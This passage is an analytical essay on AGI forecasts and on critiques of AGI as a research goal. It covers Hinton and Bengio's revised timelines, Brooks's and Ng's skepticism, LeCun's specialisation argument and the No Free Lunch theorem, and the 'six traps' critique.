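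Dafoe and Russell's counterexample is a leading physicist's failure to foresee a breakthrough in his own field. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as “moonshine”. Less than a day later, Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction, and designs for reactors and weapons followed within years.

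Rodney Brooks draws the opposite lesson from nuclear physics. He has said that Newton's years of work on alchemy were bound to fail because turning one element into another is a nuclear process, and nobody in Newton's time knew that atoms had a nucleus. Brooks suspects that AI researchers may also be working with “the wrong kind of stuff”, in which case AGI could be 300 years off.

People failed to see a path both in 1933, when the wait was one day, and in Newton's time, when it was more than two centuries. Szilard, unlike Newton, worked after physicists had found the nucleus and the neutron. AI researchers disagree about whether they already have the equivalent basic ingredients for AGI. Not seeing a path to AGI is therefore a decent reason to choose other work, but a weak reason to believe that AGI is far off.

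### Working on what can be measured

The argument is stronger on measurement. Hinton told Maclean's that in 2009 a couple of graduate students in his lab took a few months to beat speech-recognition technology that many people had refined for thirty years. They knew this because the field had an agreed error rate. In the following years other error rates fell steeply, and people who had published papers dismissing neural networks started using them. Without a shared measure, the dispute over neural networks might have lasted much longer.

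Work on measurable problems also produced much of the basis for today's general systems. Yoshua Bengio, who worked with Hinton to revive neural networks, showed in 2003 that a network could learn patterns in language by predicting the next word, TIME reported. His group's later work on attention, which lets a network pick out the relevant parts of its input, led to the transformer, the design behind large language models. A researcher who spent those years reducing errors in speech recognition or translation may have contributed more to AGI than most people who pursued it directly.

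That supports the argument's conclusion, though it undercuts the idea that narrow and general work lie in different directions. Measurement can also mislead. The neuroscientist in Gates's collection complained that most papers at the big conferences showed only that a method beat its competitors, since companies pay for small gains in performance, and that few researchers examined what their networks had learned. If the methods stopped improving, people who had only chased scores wouldn't know why. The interviewee added that scaling up existing systems without understanding them was “not the type of work that I want to be doing”, and admitted that this might bias the forecast.

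AGI may also become measurable. Nilsson had no test to offer when his sponsors asked what his general-purpose robot was going to do. Researchers now have several, including the ability scores and cognitive profiles described earlier. Fortune (2026) noted in March that some computer scientists still avoid the term because they consider it undefined and unmeasurable. Ng called AGI “a term of hype” in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), his New Year letter to readers, but he also proposed a new version of the Turing test to determine whether anyone has built it. These tests conflict, so a researcher who adopts one may optimise the wrong thing. Still, the objection that nobody can measure progress toward AGI is weaker now than it was in 2005.

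### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

In 2023 the two best-known researchers who thought AGI was far off changed their minds. Smithsonian magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* reported that Hinton had long thought neural networks inferior to the brain, until several years of progress made him doubt it. He cut his estimate of the time until AGI from as much as fifty years to between five and twenty, and left Google to speak freely about the dangers.

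In 2016 Hinton named a threshold for network size based on his count of the brain's synapses. By 2023 the largest networks had up to trillions of parameters, still about a thousand times fewer than that count, but they could already produce fluent language and do a good deal of reasoning, and they were good enough to change his mind.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that he had thought human-level AI plausible but “decades to centuries away”. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed and realised that such systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then made clear progress on deliberate reasoning. Bengio had argued in his papers that deep learning lacked ingredients for that kind of reasoning, yet OpenAI had probably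 changed little except the amount of computing, training and data. He had also spent two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. His new estimate for human-level AI was five to twenty years, with 90 percent confidence.

Bengio thought human-level AI was far off, but by his own account he had still been racing to close the gap between existing systems and human intelligence. The distance made him worry less about the risks. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them, and since human-level AI would probably work quite differently, he saw little point in designing safety mechanisms for it yet. He was glad that other people studied safety. He now considers this attitude short-sighted, and after 2023 he moved his research toward safety.

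Bengio and Hinton's changes of mind don't establish when AGI will arrive. TIME quotes Bengio as saying that they reached much the same conclusion without talking to each other, but they were looking at the same few models, and Bengio warns that bias probably affects his thinking too. Their changes of mind are better evidence about how much warning researchers will get. Ng's comparison is reassuring because people would have to land on Mars, build towns and raise several generations before it became crowded, so the problem would be obvious long in advance. But Bengio's estimate went from “decades to centuries” to “5 to 20 years” within months, after a lifetime in the field. A researcher who plans to start worrying when AGI looks close may not get decades of notice.

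Hinton's forecast hasn't changed much since 2023, when his range was about 2028 to 2043. In April 2025 he predicted superintelligent AI in 4 to 19 years, or about 2029 to 2044, though PPC Land called this a significant acceleration. By June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he also expected the gap between the best AI and Einstein to close, perhaps within twenty years.

He also still believes that forecasting has limits. "Predicting the future is like looking into fog," he says in a clip from CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting*, where a person can see clearly for a year or two and then not at all. In 2016, this was his reason for not predicting a date for human-level AI. Now he stresses that nobody ten years ago would have predicted today's systems, and that the next ten years will be just as unpredictable. His current emphasis is better, because the limits of forecasting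 make an early arrival as hard to rule out as a late one.

### Who still thinks AGI is distant

In February 2026, Andrew Ng told Fast Company that AGI was decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. He defined AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, including learning to drive. This standard is demanding because an AI that fails at even one such task does not meet it. His 2015 figure of "hundreds of years" referred to AI turning evil, and a similar figure reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) referred to machines becoming sentient, so neither shows that his AGI forecast has shortened from centuries to decades.

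Ng's opinion of the warnings has hardened. In September 2026 he called predictions of human extinction science fiction and a public-relations wave meant to shape regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). He had told a US Senate forum the same thing in 2023. This is partly a claim about other people's motives, and it could be true of some companies however far away AGI is.

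Brooks writes in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* that his forecasts for AGI in expert surveys are usually ten or twenty times longer than those of the next most pessimistic person. He told the writer Martin Ford, in an interview published by Luckbox, that “we can't point to how it's going to be done” and that some things take hundreds of years. In mid-2026 he still stood by dates he had set in 2018. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he expects no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and none before 2050 that understands its own existence, or other people, as a six-year-old does.

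Brooks deserves a hearing because he publishes dated predictions and scores them every year. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, finds that he was slightly too optimistic overall, even though readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. He attributes this to distinguishing between the speeds of research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change, which people tend to confuse. The same scorecard includes his correct prediction that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, though he had no idea that it would be language models. His record is good evidence that robots and driverless taxis spread slowly, but weaker evidence about when somebody will make a discovery, and AGI may depend on one.

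Brooks's milestones also involve bodies and self-awareness. A system could meet most cognitive definitions of AGI without resembling a faithful dog, so he could be right about 2048 even if a company reaches AGI by its own definition well before then.

Brooks is most persuasive on the value of nearer problems. One company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. In 2018 he predicted that robots able to help elderly people get out of bed, wash and use the toilet would not arrive before 2028. He now thinks even that was far too optimistic, because nobody has paid for the basic research. Many people now in middle age will need such help and may not find human carers. An engineer can justify working on that problem without having an opinion about AGI.

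### What distance means for a career

Even if the median forecast for AGI is decades away, a researcher deciding whether to ignore it should consider the chance that it arrives much sooner. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. If the median forecast is *M* years, meaning an even chance that AGI arrives within *M* years, then the chance that it arrives within *t* years is 1 − (1/2)^(*t*/*M*). With a median of 50 years, the chance that it arrives within the next ten is 1 − (1/2)^0.2, or about 13 percent.

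| Median wait | Chance each year | Within 10 years | Within a 30-year career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.7% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 30 years | 2.3% | 21% | 50% |
| 50 years | 1.4% | 13% | 34% |
| 100 years | 0.7% | 7% | 19% |

The assumption of a constant chance is crude. It fits Korb's reply to Kruel surprisingly well. His median was about 190 years away, and he gave a 10 percent chance by 2050, where the formula gives about 13 percent. The fit is poor for Nilsson, whose median was 2050. The formula gives about a 28 percent chance by 2030, but he gave 10 percent. People who think that several discoveries must come first will, like Nilsson, put less weight on the early years, so the table overstates the near-term chance they would give.

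With a median forecast of 50 years until AGI, a doctoral student has about two chances in three of finishing a career before it arrives, and a project that produces results within ten years will very probably do so before then. If she also can't think of a useful step toward AGI, she should work on something else. This argument doesn't show that the whole field should do the same. A one-in-three chance of AGI within the careers of people now starting out is large enough that some of them should prepare for it, even if most work on other things.

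With a 10-year median, distance is no longer a reason to avoid working on AGI, which has a 29 percent chance of arriving during a five-year doctorate. A timeline that short can even be a reason to avoid a nearer problem, because a general system might solve it before the specialist does. If a narrow project needs fifteen years to produce results, the chance that AGI arrives first is about 65 percent, compared with 19 percent under the 50-year median. For a two-year project, the chance is only 13 percent even with the 10-year median. A researcher might still decline to pursue AGI because she has no good idea for it, lacks the computing power or is better at something else, but those reasons don't depend on when AGI arrives.

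Bengio's 2023 range implies a median of about ten years. Ng's "decades" is vaguer, but if he means about thirty years, a student who starts work today has an even chance of seeing AGI before she retires. Thirty years leaves plenty of time to work on other things, but it is much sooner than Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars suggests.

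## The view that general intelligence is the wrong target

Some researchers would object to AGI as a goal even if it were five years away. They think the goal wrongly assumes that human intelligence is general, so a field that aims at general intelligence is either copying something narrow or attempting something impossible.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that general intelligence is the wrong target in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They want the field to aim instead at “superhuman adaptable intelligence” (SAI), meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns something new. The best known of the four authors is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was chief AI scientist at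 Meta until late 2025.

### Are people generally intelligent?

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because it is no longer hard to write a program that plays far better than he does. Evolution equipped people for tasks that mattered to their survival, such as walking and recognising objects. Those tasks feel easy to us but are hard for computers, while the reverse is true of chess, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. The researchers grant that people are remarkably good at learning new skills, but only within the range that evolution prepared them for, so a person could never learn to navigate by echoes as well as a bat, however much they practised.

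LeCun had already put this more bluntly on a podcast. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence “complete BS”*, he said people are bad at chess because their memory is too small to explore many branches of possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was “just plain incorrect” and confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk posted in support of Hassabis.

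Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that a system is general if its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compared this ideal to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, and he thinks the brain and large AI models both come close to it. The fact that people play chess imperfectly troubled him less than it impressed him that they invented the game, and built 747s, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

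Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they confuse universal intelligence with general intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, to mean adapting to any computable task given enough resources. In their view, people can do neither. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They think we feel general “because we can't perceive our blind spots”.

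They are right about the fraction. Ten yes-or-no facts about an object can combine in 1,024 ways, and there are 2^1024 (about 10^308) rules for sorting those combinations into two classes. Nobody could learn more than a tiny fraction of these rules. But no machine could either, so by this standard nothing anyone could build would be general, and the word would have no use. Hassabis's standard is too loose, because an ordinary laptop with enough memory can also carry out any computation. Nobody calls a laptop generally intelligent, because it can't work out for itself what to compute.

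Comparing people with other things that learn is more useful. A person can learn far more kinds of task than a cat or a chess program can, and people who want AGI hope to give machines this breadth. By that standard, the invention of chess is good evidence for Hassabis's view. Carlsen's losses to computers show only that someone can have a broad ability without being unbeatable at any one thing.

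### Three tests for a goal

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by capability and scope. The capability may be doing a task straight away or learning to do it. The scope may be anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as a system that does important human work. SAI is defined by learning, and its scope includes human tasks as well as important tasks that people can't do.

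They then ask whether a definition would make a good goal for the field. It has to be:

- feasible, so that someone could achieve it at least in theory;
- consistent, so that anything it describes as general really is general;
- assessable, so that it suggests intermediate steps and a way to measure progress.

They apply these tests to definitions from Hassabis, OpenAI, and Hendrycks and colleagues, and to the Google DeepMind scheme that grades breadth and skill. They also test two older definitions of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and François Chollet defined it in 2019 as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

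| Definition | Test it fails | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Consistent | Human thinking isn't general |
| Hassabis | Consistent | It covers only human tasks, and only cognitive ones |
| Chollet | Consistent | He calls human thinking general only in a limited sense |
| Google DeepMind's scheme | Feasible | Finite resources can't support high performance on so many tasks |
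| Legg and Hutter | Feasible | No finite system can do well in every computable environment |
| OpenAI's charter | Assessable | The list of tasks to check keeps growing |

Most complaints about consistency are about the word “general”. If Hendrycks and colleagues had called their target “human-level AI” throughout, the objection would mostly disappear and the research would be the same. Their definition also does well on the other tests, since it lists ten abilities to score and educated adults show that the standard is achievable.

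Goldfeder and colleagues expect this reply and answer that wording matters a great deal when it sets the goal of a whole field, because researchers who take people as the model of generality may end up merely imitating them. This worry is reasonable for tests that compare machines only with people, but less convincing for the companies, since the goal in OpenAI's charter is already to build systems that outperform people.

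The objection to OpenAI's definition is stronger. Nobody has a complete list of economically valuable work, and that work changes as technology does. An evaluator could test a large sample of jobs, but would have to decide which jobs to include and how much weight to give each one.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

The claim that true generality isn't feasible rests largely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s. Goldfeder and colleagues take the theorem to mean that no general-purpose learning algorithm works best for every problem.

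A small example shows how the theorem works. A forager finds red, blue and black berries, and each kind is either edible or not. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules for which kinds are edible. She learns whether the red and blue berries are edible and has to guess about the black ones. One method is to guess that black berries are the same as blue ones, and another is to guess the opposite.

| Red edible? | Blue edible? | Black edible? | Copying blue | Opposite of blue |
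|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| Yes | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | No | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| No | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| No | No | No | Right | Wrong |

Each method is right in four of the eight cases, and a cleverer method would do no better. Once the forager learns whether red and blue berries are edible, two rules still fit. Black berries are edible under one and inedible under the other, so any guess about them is right half the time.

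More data doesn't help a learner predict the cases it still hasn't seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine eight kinds of porridge that differ in temperature, colour and smell. There are 256 ways to label them tasty or not. Once a learner has tried six kinds, four of the 256 still fit. Whatever it guesses about the last two kinds, both guesses are right under one of these four labellings, one guess is right under two of them, and neither is right under the fourth, so on average half its guesses are again right.

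However, this reasoning treats every rule as equally likely. If that were true, knowing about one berry would tell the forager nothing about any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If black berries instead match blue ones three times out of four, perhaps because the two plants are related, then guessing that black berries are like blue ones is right 75 percent of the time, and guessing the opposite is right only 25 percent of the time.

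*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes the even spread of problems as a tool for comparing algorithms, and doesn't claim that real problems are evenly spread. Wolpert also warns that an uneven spread doesn't by itself justify any particular algorithm, because an algorithm does well only if it fits the problems that come up.

Another of Wolpert's examples shows why it is risky to draw practical advice from the theorem. Two scientists test several algorithms on data held back from training, and one picks the algorithm that does best while the other picks the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two scientists do equally well, but nobody would choose algorithms the second way. An argument from the theorem against building general models would apply equally to testing them.

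Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues offer evidence in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that real problems share structure. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that would produce it. Almost all possible data is close to random by this measure, since at most one string in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. Real datasets, however, can be compressed a great deal.

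Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether a model designed for one field could learn in another. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each column into a pixel, and gave the results to a small network of a kind designed for photographs. The network predicted well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated, which made its design badly suited to the task. In another experiment, GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences as they became more complex. Even untrained language models favoured simple sequences. They argue that this shared preference for simplicity lets one type of model learn many unrelated things.

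Their results don't show that one model can learn everything, and they note that transformers do a limited amount of computing for each input and fail at some simple problems that require repeating a step many times. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also describe a weaker version of the theorem that holds without the even spread. In this version, any method that learns from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. This rules out a learner that succeeds wherever any other learner would, but most definitions of AGI don't require one. Even Legg and Hutter's definition, the broadest in the table, comes with a measure that gives more weight to simpler environments.

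Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost nothing. This is true of tasks that have nothing in common, but a student who has learned algebra can use it in physics, accounting and carpentry without learning it three times. The theorem doesn't favour specialists either, since a protein specialist would also be right only half the time on average across every possible problem. Whether one system should do many jobs depends on how much those jobs have in common, which has to be determined by experiment.

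### Specialists and generalists in practice

Specialised systems have an excellent record in parts of science. Goldfeder and colleagues point to AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its designers chose the training data and architecture for that one task, and it greatly improved on earlier methods. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that an AI built to fold both proteins and laundry would do worse on proteins than a specialised system, unless it had a specialised part for each task. LeCun agrees in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that successful protein models are “really specialized”, though he hopes for more generic ones. The leading AI weather models are also specialised, and learn from decades of atmospheric records.

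General models are ahead in mathematics and programming. The Decoder reported that Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini programme, said in May 2026 that general models were strong in both fields and that their reasoning kept getting more general. He would probably have called them AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, though he thought they still couldn't learn from experience. GPT-6 Astra has since helped with research mathematics and office work.

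The difference between these fields probably comes from their data. Mathematicians and programmers write in symbols, which language models already handle. A computer can also run a program or check a proof, so developers can give a model huge amounts of practice. Skills such as following a definition or looking for a counterexample are useful in both subjects. A weather model has to learn from temperatures and pressures on a grid, and training it on text would not help much.

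Goldfeder and colleagues cite “negative transfer”, in which tasks trained together compete for the same parameters and learning one makes a model worse at another. Some large models reduce the problem by sending each question to a specialised group of parameters. They count this as evidence for specialisation, although a person using such a model sees one system that answers every kind of question. If specialisation inside a general model supports their view, it is hard to imagine what successful general model would be evidence against it.

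The methods have been getting more general in any case. Engineers once designed separate techniques for tasks such as recognising faces and translating sentences. A few kinds of neural network then replaced these techniques, and Goldblum and colleagues describe how transformers now handle most of these tasks. AlphaFold itself relies on attention, as language models do. AlphaZero, another Google DeepMind system, used one learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, though its makers trained a separate network for each game.

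Goldfeder and colleagues accept this trend. They agree with the computer scientist Richard Sutton's “bitter lesson” that methods that improve with more computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. They expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein model, but think the model will still do best if it trains on proteins. This sensible distinction leaves much less disagreement, because researchers can look for the most general learning method possible and still use it to train specialized models.

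A general model can also use a specialist as a tool. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest combining specialists into larger systems, with engineers designing how they work together. But if a biologist asks such a system why a crop is failing, something has to decide whether to use a protein model, a weather model or a soil test, and then interpret the results. That job takes broad knowledge, so better specialists may make a good generalist more valuable.

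There is also a commercial case for narrow tools. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, published in October 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged technology companies to build systems for particular problems, and gave Waymo's driverless cars as one good example. He cited an MIT group's finding that 95 percent of companies that tried AI in pilot studies got little or no return. That figure is more than a year old, and a pilot can fail because of how a company runs it. The day he published the piece, Marcus also announced that he had signed Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. He believes that AGI could change the world, but thinks it's a poor goal for the near term.

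In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) describe similar unevenness. They expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with less than human ability in others, in patterns unlike any person's. If so, a system could be very useful for years while failing a definition of AGI that requires human-level performance at everything. That is a good reason not to treat AGI as the only worthwhile milestone, though a lab that wants AGI could still treat the weak areas as gaps to fill.

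### Whether SAI is a new goal

SAI is a more demanding standard than AGI in most respects, although it sounds more modest. A system must be able to exceed people at any task they can do, including physical ones, while many definitions of AGI require it only to match people at cognitive tasks. SAI is easier in one way, because the system may start out not knowing how to do a task as long as it learns quickly. But a system that learned quickly enough would soon meet most definitions of AGI as well.

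The proposal from Goldfeder and colleagues also has trouble with the tests they apply to everyone else. They include tasks outside human ability only if those tasks have "utility", but they leave it to others to define utility. Without a definition, nobody can say which of those tasks an evaluator should include. They also want learning to be fast and efficient under realistic limits, but they don't say how to weigh examples against time or computing power. It is therefore unclear whether a system that learns a card game from fifty examples in a week does better than one that learns it from a million examples in an hour.

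In practice, aiming for adaptability may lead a lab back to building general models, because prior knowledge makes new tasks easier to learn. A person who speaks Spanish learns Italian quickly, and a model trained on a wide range of subjects has a similar advantage with most new tasks. Unlike Chollet's definition, the measure of SAI does not account for what a system already knows, so a lab could improve its score by training a model on as much as possible. LeCun himself tells Manyika that he hopes to train a generic model on data from many sources and then adapt it to experiments that have little data of their own.

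Language models have already done well on something close to an SAI test. GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar problems from a series that Chollet began. The result is some evidence against the view that language models adapt badly, though it doesn't show whether Astra could learn surgery.

Goldfeder and colleagues differ most from companies such as OpenAI in the route they prefer. They want to rely less on models that produce text one piece at a time, because they think small errors build up. LeCun has expressed this as a formula in lectures. If each piece has a chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that a text of *n* pieces is entirely correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With one error per thousand pieces, a text of 1,000 pieces has a 37 percent chance of being correct, and one of 5,000 has less than a 1 percent chance. But the formula assumes that mistakes can't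 be repaired, whereas a model can run its own code, get an error message and use it to fix the bug. Models now finish long computer tasks that would be almost impossible if the formula applied.

LeCun's alternative is a world model, which predicts how an action will change a system's surroundings. To plan, the system tries out actions in the model and looks for a sequence that leads to the desired result. Most of the detail in a video is unpredictable, so a model cannot predict every pixel. In the design LeCun describes to Manyika, one network therefore turns what it observes into a simpler, more abstract description, and another predicts the next description. He compares this to the gas law, which lets a chemist calculate the pressure in a container without tracking individual molecules. The main difficulty is that training can produce a network that gives the same description of everything,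 which makes the next description easy to predict but the prediction useless.

He left Meta to build such systems. Fortune (2025) reported that his company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, is based in Paris and aims to build AI that understands physics, remembers what has happened and can plan complex actions. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 from investors including Nvidia and Samsung, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. heise online's *World model instead of LLM* describes this as the largest first funding round of its kind in Europe. The funding shows that investors take the approach seriously, but it isn't evidence that it works.

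LeCun is still trying to build human-level AI, which is what most people mean by AGI. He argues that world models are necessary for it, according to WIRED's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI*. He told Manyika that there was "no question in my mind" that machines would one day be as intelligent as people in all domains, and he introduced his objection to the term AGI as "a question of vocabulary".

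LeCun's disagreement with Hassabis is also narrower than it looks. Fortune (2026) reported that both men said at Davos in January 2026 that language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it. By May, Hassabis thought AGI possible within five years, according to The Decoder. LeCun has called people who expect it in a year or two "completely delusional". That opinion comes from his doubts about language models, so his forecast would stay the same even if he dropped his objection to the word "general".

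### Michael Jordan's engineering alternative

Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed a more thorough change of goal in the 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) summarises the essay as a call for less hype and a new engineering discipline centred on people.

Jordan's essay begins with an ultrasound during his wife's pregnancy. It showed white spots around the baby's heart, and a geneticist told the couple that these raised the risk of Down's syndrome to one in twenty. A test could show whether the baby had the condition but carried a risk of killing the fetus. Jordan found that the figures came from a British study done about ten years earlier on a lower-resolution machine. He suspected that the spots on the sharper scan were just noise. The couple declined the test, and the baby was healthy.

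The problem in this story was that doctors had applied a statistical result from one place and time to another without allowing for the change of equipment. Solving it didn't require a more intelligent machine, and Jordan thought the same mistake must be causing deaths elsewhere. He called the field's traditional goal “human-imitative AI” and contrasted it with two others. One was to extend what people can do, as search engines extend memory. The other was to build “intelligent infrastructure”, networks of data, computers and devices that make services such as medicine and transport work better. He didn't think imitating people was the best way to reach either goal.

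The psychologist Stephen Hanson wrote a rebuttal to the essay. Barbara Grosz (2019) was more sympathetic in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan’s article “Artificial Intelligence”*, and credited Jordan with showing that many people had failed to separate basic understanding from engineering.

Unlike the case for SAI, Jordan's view doesn't require machines to exceed people at anything in particular. A researcher who accepted it might work on tracking where medical data came from, or on telling doctors how uncertain a result is. Pursuing AGI has helped with his first alternative more than the essay suggested, since people now use general models to extend their own abilities in writing, programming and research. A better model is less likely to solve the ultrasound problem, because no model can correct for the resolution of the machine used in an old study if nobody recorded it.

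## The view that pursuing AGI does harm

Jordan complained that imitating people is a roundabout way to build useful machines. Other researchers think that pursuing AGI does harm, though they hold opposite beliefs about its prospects. Some consider AGI largely hype and think the hype is already damaging research and public decisions. Others think the companies may well build AGI, and that nobody knows how to control it.

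### Six traps

In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors argue that talk of AGI is already doing harm by worsening six “traps”, or obstacles to choosing good research goals.

One problem Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see in pursuing AGI is the “illusion of consensus”, in which people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, told Donald Trump at the White House that AGI was coming “very, very soon”. *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of Blili-Hamelin's who works at the AI company Hugging Face, wondered what listeners thought Son was talking about. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept disagreement when people acknowledge it. Researchers who study fairness, for example, disagree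 about what it means, but they know this and can argue about it openly.

Vague goals also encourage careless claims, a trap they call “supercharging bad science”. In their example, researchers in 2022 treated a model's ability to connect specific objects with their wider visual context as evidence of “imagination”, without considering whether it matched human imagination. Eryk Salvaggio, another co-author, told Hendrix that AI developers tend to ask whether a model works, while scientists should ask whether it works for the reasons they expected. Researchers who haven't written down a prediction can interpret a good result as support for almost any theory.

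"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a judgment about what matters as a purely technical question. One of the paper's examples is Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. Although the definition looks purely mathematical, "intelligence", like "health", names something people think is good to have, so anyone who defines it is choosing which abilities are worth having. Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar choice when they gave their ten abilities equal weight, which meant deciding that memory should count as much as mathematics.

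In a "goal lottery", luck or incentives decide which goals a field adopts. Researchers chase record scores on popular tests because records bring money and reputation, even when the scores are a poor guide to how well a model serves its users. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that Chollet's ARC tests avoid this problem. The tests were supposed to encourage new approaches, but press attention has led researchers to chase high scores on them too.

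"Generality debt" is the habit of putting off hard decisions in the hope that a flexible tool will handle them. It is similar to "technical debt", which is what programmers call a shortcut that will take more work to fix later. A firm that sells software for reading chest X-rays has to decide early which patients and machines the software must work for. But a system advertised as able to learn and act in any environment has no standard operating conditions for engineers to test it under.

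The last trap is "normalized exclusion", in which the people a technology affects, and experts from other fields, have no part in setting its goals. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed between themselves that OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. That threshold has little to do with the definition in OpenAI's charter. The cost of computing also keeps people out, since even top universities have only a fraction of the computing power that large companies use.

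These problems are real, but they aren't peculiar to AGI. People who work on narrow problems chase scores too, as the neuroscientist in Gates's collection complained. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that every problem in the section on bad science exists independently of AGI, but that the term's vagueness makes them much worse. He and his colleagues support the second claim with examples, not measurements. A fair test would compare papers that present their results as steps toward AGI with similar papers that don't, counting how often the researchers stated a hypothesis beforehand and how often other people could replicate the result. If both sets did equally well, it would be hard to blame AGI for the bad science.

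### Many goals in place of one

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to name specific goals, pursue many of them by different methods, and let more people help choose the goals. This could mean dividing computing power more evenly among projects instead of using most of it for AGI. Mitchell gives the example of assistive technology, which she used to work on. Its goal is to help people, and developers have to study closely what it does for them. She thinks excitement about AGI pushes this kind of analysis aside.

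If the field insists on a single overarching goal, they suggest “the support and benefit of human beings”. That is even vaguer than AGI, and OpenAI already says its mission is to benefit all of humanity. They answer that researchers have established ways to check whether a technology meets the needs of its users or patients. This is true of a particular tool, but it doesn't help much with deciding whether a hearing aid or a malaria vaccine should come first.

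They also consider the reply that the field should keep AGI as its aim and define it better. They credit the Google DeepMind scheme that grades breadth and skill with avoiding the illusion of consensus, and they concede that someone might find a version of the goal that avoids the other traps. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix he had been surprised by how thoughtful many accounts of AGI were. But he and his colleagues still give three reasons for dropping it:

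- People often adopt AGI because they want one vision to unify the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals.
- However carefully researchers define it, the words “intelligence” and “general” seem to promise something good for every need, so people who want more power or money can attach any hope or fear to them.
- In the pursuit of AGI, researchers often lose sight of the people the technology is for.

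The second reason is the most convincing. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was still using the term this loosely when he launched Astra, eight years after the company published a definition. The first is weaker, because a field can share a distant goal while its members work on many nearer ones. For example, Bengio was trying to close the gap with human intelligence when his group did the work on attention that improved translation.

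Defenders of AGI mostly point to results. The companies that pursued it have produced models that people use every day for specific purposes, including some that nobody planned. A critic can answer that the same money might have done more good elsewhere. We can't observe what would have happened, but some evidence is still possible. The case for spreading resources would be strong if specialised projects with a modest share of the computing power regularly produced more benefit per dollar in medicine or education than general models did. It would be weak if teams in those fields kept abandoning their own systems for general ones, as many translators and programmers have.

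### AGI as an excuse

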